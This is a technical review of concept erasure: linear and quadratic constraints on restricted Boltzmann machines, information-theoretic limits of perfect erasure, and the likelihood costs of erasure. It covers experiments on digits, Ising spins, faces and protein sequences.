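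A fixed map can still make existing information easier to learn. In most of Quirke and Belrose's comparisons, the label-free variant slowed learning less than LEACE did, although it removes further directions after applying LEACE. For ConvNeXt, the description length fell slightly below that for unedited images. The researchers suspected that removing directions with very large variance helps training in general. Results with pixels rescaled beforehand were ambiguous on this point, because the variant then slowed the perceptron and LeNet more than LEACE did, but the two modern networks less.

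## When a label can be erased completely

A label is completely erased when its mutual information with the representation is zero. For the hidden-unit inputs of an RBM, this means that the inputs have exactly the same distribution in every class:

P(I | u = 1) = P(I | u = 0).

If the data in each class are normally distributed, the linear and quadratic constraints together erase the label completely. This is because weighted sums of jointly normal variables are also jointly normal, and a mean and a covariance matrix determine a normal distribution. If these normally distributed classes already have the same covariance matrix, the linear constraint is enough. For other distributions, equal class means and covariances do not generally guarantee complete erasure.

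Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues prove a related result for data that are normally distributed as a whole, rather than within each class. They also give an example in which erasing the label requires setting every weight to zero.

### Gaussian data with a linear label

Suppose the data v follow a multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix C. A linear rule with a fixed vector r and a fixed number c assigns the label:

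P(u = 1 | v) = σ(r · v + c).

The label then depends on the data only through the score s = r · v. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the linear constraint alone reduces MI(u; I) to zero.

The inputs and the score are all weighted sums of the same Gaussian vector, so they are jointly Gaussian. The covariance between one input and the score is

⟨(w_μ · v)(r · v)⟩ = w_μᵀCr.

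Suppose this is zero for every hidden unit. Let y be the list (I, s) and K its covariance matrix. K then consists of two separate blocks, one for the inputs and one for the score, and so does its inverse. The density of y is proportional to

exp(−½ yᵀK⁻¹y),

and with two blocks the exponent is a term in I plus a term in s. The density is therefore a function of I times a function of s, which means that the inputs and the score are independent. Since the label depends on the data only through the score, the inputs are independent of the label as well. (If some inputs are combinations of others, K has no inverse, but the argument still works for a subset of inputs that determines the rest.)

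This step needs joint normality. If x is a standard normal variable and a fair coin toss decides whether y equals x or −x, then x and y are both normal and are uncorrelated, but they are still dependent because they always have the same absolute value.

It remains to show that the linear constraint makes w_μᵀCr zero, which it does if q⁽¹⁾ is parallel to Cr. Take any vector n with nᵀCr = 0. By the argument above, n · v is independent of the score. Because the data have mean zero, q⁽¹⁾ is simply ⟨u v⟩, and

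n · q⁽¹⁾ = ⟨σ(s + c)(n · v)⟩ = ⟨σ(s + c)⟩⟨n · v⟩ = 0.

Every vector perpendicular to Cr is therefore also perpendicular to q⁽¹⁾, so q⁽¹⁾ must be a multiple of Cr. The published proof stops there, but if q⁽¹⁾ were zero, the constraint would restrict nothing. We know q⁽¹⁾ is not zero because r · q⁽¹⁾ = ⟨σ(s + c)s⟩, which is positive since σ(s + c) increases with s and s averages zero.

For example, let v have two coordinates with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and let the label be the sign of the first, which is the limit of a very steep linear rule. Then r points along (1, 0) and Cr along (1, 0.5). The constraint allows the weight vector (1, −2). The resulting input, v₁ − 2v₂, has zero covariance with v₁ and so carries no information about the label. Weights perpendicular to r would instead give the input v₂, whose sign matches the label two thirds of the time.

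The proof also works for other rules based on the score, provided the label correlates with the score. If class 1 consisted of the points with |s| > 1, the class means would be equal, q⁽¹⁾ would be zero, and the linear constraint would remove nothing.

### A label set by the length of the data vector

The unfavourable example uses standard Gaussian data, with N independent coordinates of variance 1, and labels each point by its distance from the origin:

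u = 0 if |v| ≤ 1, and u = 1 if |v| > 1.

Each coordinate of v carries information about this label. In class 0 it always lies between −1 and 1, but over the whole dataset it falls outside that range 32 percent of the time. The data have the same distribution in every direction, so the same is true of the component of v along any unit vector. Multiplying that component by a nonzero number does not change how much information it carries about the label. Every nonzero weight vector therefore gives its hidden unit an input that has positive mutual information with the label, and adding more hidden units cannot reduce that information. Only W = 0 erases the label, and an RBM with W = 0 draws every visible unit independently of the others.

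The two constraints behave very differently here. Both classes are symmetric about the origin, so their means are zero, q⁽¹⁾ = 0 and the linear constraint is empty. By rotational symmetry, q⁽²⁾ must be a multiple of the identity matrix,

q⁽²⁾ = κ Id, with κ = (1/N)(⟨u|v|²⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨|v|²⟩).

The number κ is positive because class 1 contains the longer vectors. In two dimensions it is about 0.30. The quadratic constraint for one hidden unit is then κ|w|² = 0, which also forces W = 0. This is the worst case of the earlier limit on dimensions.

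The information that makes exact erasure impossible can be very small. In two dimensions, one coordinate carries about 0.33 of the label's 0.97 bits. If v instead has 784 coordinates and the threshold is the median length, so that the classes are balanced, a single input carries only about 0.0006 bits. Many inputs together still carry much more. With 392 perpendicular weight vectors of equal length, adding the squares of the inputs and comparing the sum with its median predicts the label correctly about 75 percent of the time.

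The example also depends on the inputs being linear in the data. No nonzero weight matrix can erase the label completely, but a nonlinear edit can. Dividing each vector by its length would erase the label and keep the vector's direction, because the direction of a standard Gaussian vector is independent of its length.

### Real data meet neither set of assumptions

The Ising model only half meets the theorem's assumptions. Its label is a linear rule, the sign of the sum of the spins, but the spins are not Gaussian. At low temperatures the spin configurations form two separate groups, and as the isolated-spin example showed, the cubes of linearly constrained inputs can still reveal the majority. The digits fit the assumptions even less well. Wide classifiers recovered nearly the whole bit after the linear constraint, which could not have happened if the assumptions were close to true.

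The theorem also relies on continuous data. Removing one direction from a Gaussian merges whole lines of points, each containing points that could belong to either class. The earlier one-to-one argument showed that removing q⁽¹⁾ from binary images may merge none of them, in which case the exact inputs keep all the information. A single input may look nearly Gaussian because it adds up many pixels, but the proof requires all the inputs and the score to be jointly Gaussian.

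The two cases are still a useful guide. The linear constraint should leave little label information when the classes are roughly Gaussian and differ mainly in their means. It should leave a lot when they differ in spread or shape, and a stronger linear constraint may then have to remove much of the representation to erase the rest.

### How much can survive perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) uses information theory to study how much of a representation could in principle survive erasure if the edit need not be linear. Let x be the original representation and z an edited version computed from x alone, possibly with added randomness. The paper defines perfect erasure as MI(z; u) = 0, meaning that z shares no mutual information with the label u. It measures utility by MI(z; x), the information that z keeps about x.

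Expanding the information that z carries about x and u together in two ways gives

MI(z; x) + MI(z; u | x) = MI(z; u) + MI(z; x | u).

MI(z; u | x) is zero because z depends on the label only through x, and perfect erasure makes MI(z; u) zero. What remains is

MI(z; x) = MI(z; x | u) ≤ H(x | u).

The two sides are equal exactly when z and the label together determine x. If x determines the label, H(x | u) equals H(x) − H(u), so perfect erasure loses at least H(u) bits of information about x, the entropy of the label. For 1,000 equally common images, half in each class, that leaves at most 8.97 of the original 9.97 bits.

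The exclusive-or example reaches this limit. Its four points carry 2 bits of information and its label carries 1, so an edit that erases the label can keep at most 1 bit. The quadratic constraint leaves one coordinate, which carries that 1 bit.

The paper also considers edits that leave some label information. If an edit must keep at least R bits about x, the smallest possible leakage ε(R) satisfies

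max(0, R − H(x | u)) ≤ ε(R) ≤ R × MI(u; x)/H(x).

A simple edit that shows x with probability R/H(x) and a blank otherwise achieves the upper limit. The text at one point calls this limit the minimum leakage, but a better edit may leak less.

Perfect erasure can also leave nothing. Suppose x is a single black-or-white pixel that correlates with a two-class label. *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) proves that no edit can then keep any information about the pixel without revealing something about the label. More possible values help. With n values and K classes, one can look for numbers g(x), not all zero, that satisfy

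Σ_x P(x | u) g(x) = 0 for every class u.

These are K equations in n unknowns, so a nonzero solution always exists when n is larger than K. If g is such a solution and δ is small, an edit that outputs 1 with probability ½ + δg(x) outputs 1 half the time in every class but still depends on x. If the pixel has two possible values and there are two classes, the only solution is zero unless the pixel is independent of the label. *Extended Functional Representation Lemma* (2024) cites the general form of this condition, which is that information can pass only if the matrix linking the label and the data has no inverse.

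### When an edit can reach the limit

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives a condition that the data must meet for an edit without randomness to reach the limit. It assumes that x takes finitely many values and that no value occurs in more than one class. The edit must keep different values within a class distinct, and its output must have the same distribution in every class. The classes must therefore have the same number of possible values and the same list of probabilities, apart from their order. The edit then matches each value in one class with an equally probable value in another and gives both the same output.

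If the probabilities differ, the limit cannot be reached, according to the paper, which instead uses a random edit that keeps somewhat less information. This method chooses one output distribution for all classes and pairs it with each class to lose as little information as possible. Finding the best pairing is computationally hard, but a fast approximation comes within 0.53 bits of it.

The matching condition applies only to edits without randomness. Coban, Shkel and Telatar (2026) note in *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* that random edits can always reach the limit when the data determine the label. One way is to replace each digit image with a pair of images, a 0 followed by a 1. One is the original, and the other is drawn at random from the other class. The pair has the same distribution whichever digit was real, so it reveals nothing about the label, but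 anyone who knows the label can pick out the original.

When classes overlap, the limit may be unreachable. For two classes, Coban and colleagues prove that an edit can reach it if and only if every value that occurs in both classes has the same probability in each. The pixel from the quadratic LEACE example doesn't meet this condition, because it is 0 or 1 with probability ½ each in class 0, but 0 or 1 with probability ¼ each and 0.5 with probability ½ in class 1. With balanced classes, the limit, H(x | u), is 1.25 bits. The best edit that sees only the pixel keeps 0 and 1 as they are and changes 0.5 to one of them at random, which erases the label but keeps only 0.75 bits. With more than two classes, matching probabilities are still necessary but no longer sufficient, and deciding whether the limit is reachable is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

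*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the matching idea to continuous representations by giving each class its own smooth, invertible map to a shared distribution. In the vector-length example, such a map can replace each vector's length with its percentile within its class and keep the direction. The percentile is uniformly distributed in both classes, so the result is independent of the label, and the original vector can be recovered from the result and the label.

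This works because the length identifies the class without error. Saillenfest's theory assumes that a predictor can do the same for any representation. But it also assumes that every class can produce every representation, which makes an error-free predictor impossible. Saillenfest treats the predictor as an idealisation and shows that the practical method can't match the distributions exactly when the predictor makes mistakes.

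### Tests of the matching method

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* compares real edits with the theoretical limit, using generated three-dimensional points in two classes that shared no values. The experiment used 10,000 examples per class and estimated leakage and utility with classifiers. Iterative nullspace projection and LEACE kept most of the information about the points but leaked the label. Two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, hid the label but lost much of the other information. The matching method reached the limit when the two classes had the same probabilities. When the probabilities differed, it still erased the label but kept less information than the limit allows.

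These tests supplied the conditions that the theory requires. They also measured utility by how well a classifier could identify the original point, which is little evidence that the edited data are convenient to use. If all values are equally common, any one-to-one matching reaches the limit, even one that pairs points at random. A random matching could scatter similar points and make other properties much harder to learn. The paired-image edit also makes other properties harder to recover, because someone who wants to know how thick the original digit's strokes were would see two digits without knowing which was real. Mutual information with x includes what someone could recover once they know the label, so it can overstate what an ordinary classifier could use without it.

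The researchers also removed gender from GloVe word vectors and religion from OpenAI text embeddings of online comments. In both cases the matching method leaked less than the other methods, with utility similar to that of the nonlinear ones. But the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples, in up to 3,072 dimensions, so the guarantee of perfect erasure no longer applied. They measured leakage with the scikit-learn library's default neural network, which has a single hidden layer of 100 units, and a stronger classifier might have detected more leakage.

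### Guarantees from reconstruction and independence

Simai and colleagues reach the same limit by requiring that a second network, the decoder, can reconstruct x from z and the label. They assume that the original representation has the form

x = f(k, u),

where k stands for everything other than the label. The function f never gives the same x for two different pairs (k, u), and k is independent of u. They state the main theorem for discrete variables.

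Suppose z is independent of the label and the decoder reconstructs x perfectly. The equation for perfect erasure becomes

MI(z; x) = H(x | u) − H(x | z, u) = H(x | u) = H(k).

The second term is zero because z and u determine x. The last equality holds because, for a fixed label, x and k determine each other, and k is independent of the label. The edited representation therefore keeps as much information as any representation can when the label is completely erased, and k can be recovered exactly from z and the label.

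Independence alone protects against nonlinear probes, since no classifier can predict a label from something independent of it. The reconstruction condition ensures that the edit does not achieve this by discarding everything. The theorem establishes what a representation that meets both conditions would guarantee, but, as Simai and colleagues say explicitly, it does not show that training will find one.

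The paper also covers imperfect reconstruction. If the mean squared reconstruction error is at most ε, and recovering k from x magnifies errors by at most a factor of L, then k can be recovered with mean squared error at most L²ε. This bound applies only to what the edit preserves. The paper gives no corresponding bound on label leakage when z is only approximately independent of the label.

Besides missing relationships that aren't smooth, HSIC with a fixed Gaussian kernel can be lowered without erasing anything. Simai and colleagues prove that shrinking a representation towards zero can make it as small as one likes without changing the mutual information. To keep training from lowering their penalty this way, they rescale every z to length 1 before computing HSIC and adjust the kernel's width to the data.

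They tested the method on short biographies, removing gender and then predicting one of 28 professions. The table gives approximate accuracies in percent. The range for Obliviator covers its versions with and without profession labels, at a similar level of gender leakage.

| Language model | Gender | Profession, new method | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56–61 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
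| DeepSeek | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| LLaMA | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

The new method kept more profession information at every comparison point. The probes were fairly strong, with five hidden layers of 128 units, and the researchers trained each one three times and kept its highest gender accuracy. Always guessing "male" would be right for 53.7 percent of the biographies. The gender probe beat that by about 2 percentage points for BERT and 9 for LLaMA, so neither erasure was complete. The researchers also trained every method with five random seeds and reported the run with the best trade-off, so a typical run may do worse.

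Independence between k and the label is the least realistic assumption, because professions, for example, are not equally common among men and women. Simai and colleagues tested what happens when it fails, using synthetic data in which k had three independent Gaussian coordinates. They computed a score

α k₁ + √(1 − α²) × noise

and used its quartile as a four-class label. At α = 0 the label is independent of k, and at α = 1 it is the quartile of k₁.

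The probe's accuracy on the edited representation stayed near chance (25 percent) for every α. The two coordinates unrelated to the label remained almost perfectly recoverable, while k₁ became gradually harder to recover as α increased. Some loss is unavoidable, since at α = 1 the exact value of k₁ determines the label. But the position of k₁ within its quartile is independent of the label, so an edit could in principle preserve that position even at α = 1.

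## What erasure costs, and gathering the label on one unit

Constraining an RBM's weights also makes the RBM a worse model of its data. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues measured the damage as a loss of log-likelihood, the average of log P(v), on test data. They compared an unconstrained RBM with a fully constrained one, and with one in which a single released unit was exempt from the constraint. This gives two costs:

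cost of partial erasure = L_unconstrained − L_constrained,

cost of disentanglement = L_unconstrained − L_released.

The researchers use "disentanglement" to mean gathering label information on one or a few hidden units. This should harm the model less than erasure does, because the unit released from the constraint can still represent the difference between the class means.

The paper says the cost of disentanglement cannot be negative if the constrained and unconstrained RBMs have the same number of hidden units and the same regularisation. This is true of the best log-likelihood they can reach on the training data, since any weights allowed in the constrained RBM are also allowed in the unconstrained one. It isn't strictly true of test data, where the constraint can improve the log-likelihood by reducing overfitting.

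### Estimating the likelihood from both sides

The log-likelihood of a data point is log P̃(v) − log Z, where P̃(v) is the sum of e^(−E(v, h)) over all hidden states. P̃(v) is easy to compute because the hidden units don't interact with each other. Z is the sum of P̃(v) over every possible data point, and there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible digit images.

The researchers estimated Z with annealed importance sampling. The method starts from a model with no weights, whose visible units are independent. Its constant Z₀ is easy to calculate. If one draws images from this model and averages the ratio P̃(v)/P̃₀(v), the expected result is

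Σ_v [P̃₀(v)/Z₀] × [P̃(v)/P̃₀(v)] = Z/Z₀.

In practice a single step fails, because the average depends on extremely rare images with very large ratios. Annealed importance sampling therefore moves through many intermediate models, each slightly closer to the trained RBM. At each step it records the ratio for the current image and then updates the image by Gibbs sampling. The product of all the ratios still has an expected value of Z/Z₀ but varies much less.

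The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so estimates of log Z from a limited number of runs tend to be too low, which makes the log-likelihoods too high. A reverse procedure starts from the trained RBM and gradually removes its weights, giving estimates of log Z that tend to be too high. If the two estimates nearly agree, the true value probably lies between them. For an RBM trained on the digits, the researchers plotted 100 runs in each direction against the number of intermediate models. They give no margins of error for the drop in log-likelihood caused by erasure.

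### The costs for digits, spins and proteins

The table gives the costs of the linear constraint, and the brackets show each cost as a percentage of the unconstrained log-likelihood. The researchers left out the faces to save computation and report no likelihood costs for the quadratic constraint.

| Data | Unit of measurement | Every hidden unit constrained | One unit released |
|---|---|---|---|
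| Digits 0 and 1 | per pixel | 0.016 (30%) | 0.005 (10%) |
| Spins, 64 by 64 grid, β = 0.44 | per spin | 0.18 (40%) | about 0 (about 0%) |
| KH protein domain | per site | 0.09 (6%) | 0.04 (3%) |

The paper does not say whether these figures are in nats or bits. For the spins, the log-likelihood of a well-fitted model should be close to minus the entropy of the data. At β = 0.44, the exact entropy of an infinite grid is about 0.31 nats, or 0.45 bits, per spin. The spin figures look like bits, since 0.18 is 40 percent of 0.45.

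In either unit, the cost of full constraint is far larger than the information in the label. It totals about 12.5 per image for the digits, 5.6 per sequence for the proteins and 737 per configuration for the spins, while a two-class label has at most 1 bit of entropy. The cost is this high because the constraint removes more than the label. It also prevents the model from making pixels or spins vary together along q⁽¹⁾, even within a class.

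For the spins, erasure harms prediction more as the inverse temperature β rises. At low β the spins are nearly random, so ignoring the majority barely affects a model's predictions. Most spins agree when β is high, and ignoring the majority then makes every spin harder to predict.

In the spin RBMs, the linear constraint reduces log-likelihood by nearly 1 bit per spin at very low temperatures and not at all when β is zero. The probability of a configuration is proportional to the product of cosh I_μ(v) over the hidden units. The constraint makes each unit's weights sum to zero, so every input is zero when all spins point up or all point down. The product is then 1, its lowest possible value, and neither configuration can have a probability above 1/2^N. But at very low temperatures the data consist almost entirely of these two configurations, and an unconstrained RBM can give each a probability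 of nearly one half. When β is zero, the spins are independent, and an RBM with all weights set to zero satisfies the constraint and fits them perfectly.

Releasing one unit from the constraint recovers almost all of the lost log-likelihood for the spins, about two thirds for the digits and a little over half for the proteins. The researchers describe the remaining losses as small, with the proteins as a partial exception. For the digits, though, a loss of 0.005 per pixel adds up to 3.9 per image. The unconstrained RBM therefore gives a typical test image about 15 times the probability that the RBM with one released unit does if the figure is in bits, or about 50 times if it is in nats.

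### A Gaussian model with an exact solution

To see where these costs come from, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues analysed a simpler RBM. All its units take real values except one hidden unit, h*, which is either +1 or −1 and represents the class. For each value of h*, the data follow a normal distribution, and the two distributions have the same shape but different centres.

Suppose each visible variable is in units of its own standard deviation, and let C̃ be the average covariance matrix within the classes. If a real-valued hidden unit has a weight vector of squared length s along an eigenvector of C̃ with eigenvalue λ, it changes the average log-likelihood by

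½[sλ + ln(1 − s)].

The first term is the benefit of allowing more variation in that direction, and the second is the cost of spreading probability over a larger region. Setting the slope with respect to s to zero gives s = 1 − 1/λ, and the contribution becomes

½(λ − 1 − ln λ).

A squared length can't be negative, so a hidden unit is useful only where λ is above 1. In the best model, the hidden units correspond to the largest such eigenvalues, and the log-likelihood is the sum of their contributions plus terms that don't depend on these weights. The published formula also contains −log cosh(g · q⁽¹⁾), where g is the vector of visible biases. For balanced classes, this term is zero if h* has its own trained bias, as in the supplement's version of the model.

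The linear constraint replaces C̃ with PC̃P, where P is the projection that removes q⁽¹⁾ in the same units. The Poincaré separation theorem limits how far this can lower the eigenvalues. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the original eigenvalues in decreasing order and λ₁⊥, λ₂⊥, … are those after projection, then

λ₁ ≥ λ₁⊥ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₂⊥ ≥ … ≥ λ_N ≥ λ_N⊥ = 0.

Each eigenvalue can fall at most to the next one down. Since ½(λ − 1 − ln λ) increases with λ above 1, the constraint can only lower this part of the log-likelihood. The theorem also limits the total loss. In the worst case every eigenvalue falls to the next one down, and the sum loses at most the contribution of λ₁, however many hidden units the model has.

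For example, take two dimensions with eigenvalues 4 and 2, and ignore the class term. Their contributions are 0.81 and 0.15 nats, or 0.96 in total. If the forbidden direction is at 45 degrees to both eigenvectors, the one remaining direction has a variance of ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3. It contributes 0.45 nats, so the constraint reduces the total by about 0.51 nats. Forbidding the first eigenvector would reduce it by 0.81 nats, and forbidding the second by 0.15. The reduction is therefore large when the class means differ along a direction in which the data also vary a lot within each class.

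This loss is the cost of disentanglement in the Gaussian model, because h* still accounts for the difference between the class means. Constraining h* as well adds a further cost. The paper obtains the fully constrained likelihood by replacing q⁽¹⁾ with zero, but its formula omits a term that then changes. If the label is coded as ±1 and each point's class is treated as known, as in the paper's derivation, restoring this term gives an additional cost of

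½|q⁽¹⁾|² nats.

For the spins, every component of q⁽¹⁾ equals the magnetisation m, so the additional loss in log-likelihood is m²/2 per spin. It is zero without magnetisation and about 0.41 nats at β = 0.5, where m is 0.91. Real spins are not Gaussian, so these values are approximate, but they rise with β as the measured losses do. The researchers also calculated the Gaussian model's losses for all three datasets. They report that the relative changes match those in the binary RBMs fairly well, although the absolute log-likelihoods are not comparable.

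### How a released unit controls the label

The constraint does not force label information onto the released unit. It gathers there because training maximises the likelihood, and this is the only unit that can represent the difference between the class means. In the Gaussian model, the best weights for h* are

w* = (Id − WWᵀ)q⁽¹⁾,

where W contains the weights of the other hidden units. If these are orthogonal to q⁽¹⁾, then Wᵀq⁽¹⁾ is zero and w* equals q⁽¹⁾. Without the constraint, w* also depends on the other units' weights and generally points elsewhere. The trained binary RBMs behaved similarly. For the digits, the released unit's weights resembled q⁽¹⁾ up to an overall scale, and for the spins they were nearly equal on every site.

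To generate data from one class, the researchers fixed the released unit at 0 or 1 and drew the other units by Gibbs sampling. Switching the unit on adds w*_i to the total input of each visible unit i, which pushes the whole image towards one class mean. The constrained units do not respond to a shift along q⁽¹⁾, so the push does not directly affect them. This probably helps explain why other features of an image often survive the switch, at least at first.

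For the faces, the researchers trained one RBM for glasses and another for smiling. The generated faces formed two groups along q⁽¹⁾, one for each state of the released unit. When the researchers flipped the unit halfway through a run, the faces gained or lost the attribute smoothly, and most other features were still recognisable just after the flip. They judged this by eye and did not measure how much the rest of the face had changed.

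For the spins, flipping the released unit reversed the majority direction. The constrained units had learned local patterns among neighbouring spins, much like those in an unconstrained RBM.

For the digits, the generated images changed from 0s to 1s after a short transition. To check their quality, the researchers trained two more RBMs, one only on 0s and one only on 1s, and used them to score the generated images. The scores were similar to those of real digits. This is better evidence than visual inspection, because the scoring models were not used to generate the images. But the scores do not measure variety, since a model that produced the same good 1 every time would also score well.

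The method extends to four digits, 0 to 3, with three released units, one each for 1, 2 and 3. Each unit may respond to the vector q_d⁽¹⁾ of its own digit but must be orthogonal to the vectors of the other two. The unit for 1 therefore receives the same average input from 2s and 3s. Because the vectors for all four digits add up to zero, if 1s give this unit a higher average input, 0s must give it a lower one. The same holds for the other two units, so 0s give all three their lowest average input, which is why 0 corresponds to all three being off. Starting from a real 1, the researchers generated 1s, 2s and 3s by switching on the corresponding unit, and then 0s by switching all three off.

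### Switching proteins between bacteria and eukaryotes

The protein experiment used about 11,000 bacterial and 38,000 eukaryotic sequences of the KH domain, each aligned to 62 positions. Each position holds one of 20 amino acids or a gap. The researchers gave less weight to sequences with many close relatives in the dataset and gave the two classes equal total weight.

The released unit learned recognisable differences between the classes. Bacterial sequences often have gaps around positions 35 to 40, and the unit had negative weights for gaps there, so gaps pushed it towards its bacterial state. It ignored features common to both classes, such as a pair of glycines in the loop that helps the domain bind DNA and RNA. When the unit was fixed in either state, the amino acid frequencies in the generated sequences closely matched those in the corresponding class. For example, the bacterial state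 produced a lysine after the glycine loop, as is common in bacteria but not in eukaryotes.

The researchers also flipped the unit halfway through runs of 1,024 Gibbs steps. A linear classifier detected the change of class before the sequences' log-likelihood settled at its new level. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the sequences kept other features for a while after changing class. The classifier is a limited check on the change of class because it mainly detects differences between class averages, which the released unit controls. It could miss differences in how amino acids vary together. The researchers also did not make or test any of the proteins.

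### The constrained units still hold label information

A released unit makes the label easy to control but does not remove it from the other units. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues acknowledge this, citing the deeper classifiers that recovered the label from their fully constrained models.

The classifier tests in the 2023 study used models in which every unit was constrained. In *Manipulating specificity in biological sequences with representation learning*, a thesis co-supervised by Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Boccato (2025) released one of an RBM's 150 hidden units, applied the linear constraint to the rest, and trained classifiers on the inputs of the constrained units. A linear classifier was right 55 percent of the time, about the share of the more common class. A network with one hidden layer of 16 units made no errors, which contradicts Boccato's statement elsewhere in the thesis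 that the constrained units carry negligible information about the class. Boccato does not mention a held-out test set, so the network's perfect score may be somewhat optimistic.

### Later use in protein design

According to Di Sarra and colleagues, researchers can steer an RBM through its hidden units to design proteins from a chosen subfamily, but have yet to explore this advantage fully. Boccato's thesis is a direct attempt to do this with the linear and quadratic constraints.

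The first experiments used lattice proteins, simplified chains of 27 amino acids folded into a 3 by 3 by 3 cube. There are 103,406 possible folds, few enough to calculate the exact probability that a sequence takes the intended one. Boccato chose a fold that two kinds of sequence can form. One kind has positive charges at two positions and negative charges at four others, and the other has these charges reversed.

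With the linear constraint and one released unit, the generated sequences folded correctly with an average probability of 0.995. Flipping the unit mostly changed the charged positions. On average it changed 12.8 of the 27 amino acids, whereas replacing the sequence with a random training sequence of the opposite kind would have changed 24.6.

Adding the quadratic constraint lowered the average folding probability to 0.91 and made the switch less precise. Folding probability measures sample quality rather than likelihood, but the result is useful because the 2023 study did not measure how much the quadratic constraint reduces likelihood. Boccato attributes the drop to the large number of constraints, and found that applying the quadratic constraint to fewer hidden units improved folding.

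The number of constraints may not be the whole explanation. Boccato kept only the largest positive and the largest negative component of q⁽²⁾:

q⁽²⁾ ≈ λ₊q₊q₊ᵀ − λ₋q₋q₋ᵀ.

The thesis shows that the weights satisfy this version exactly when they are all orthogonal to √λ₊q₊ + √λ₋q₋, or all orthogonal to √λ₊q₊ − √λ₋q₋. Either choice removes only one direction. That direction may have been important for folding, or the strong penalty that enforced the constraint may have made training harder. Comparing with weights projected exactly onto each solution would help separate these explanations.

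Boccato then applied the linear constraint to the WW domain, a natural protein module of 30 to 40 amino acids that binds short, proline-rich stretches of other proteins. Biologists sort its sequences into four classes according to what they bind. Boccato merged two similar classes to leave three, so the released unit had three states instead of two. In the first attempt, no state represented the rarest class. Repeating the classified sequences five times to make the classes more balanced gave each class its own state.

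Switching between the two more common classes worked well, as measured by a separate RBM that earlier researchers had built to classify these sequences. Switching to the rarest class was less reliable. In one run from the first class to the third, the separate RBM classified most of the generated sequences as the second. Boccato suggests that the few labelled examples of the rarest class gave a biased estimate of its mean, and proposes testing the generated sequences in the laboratory next.
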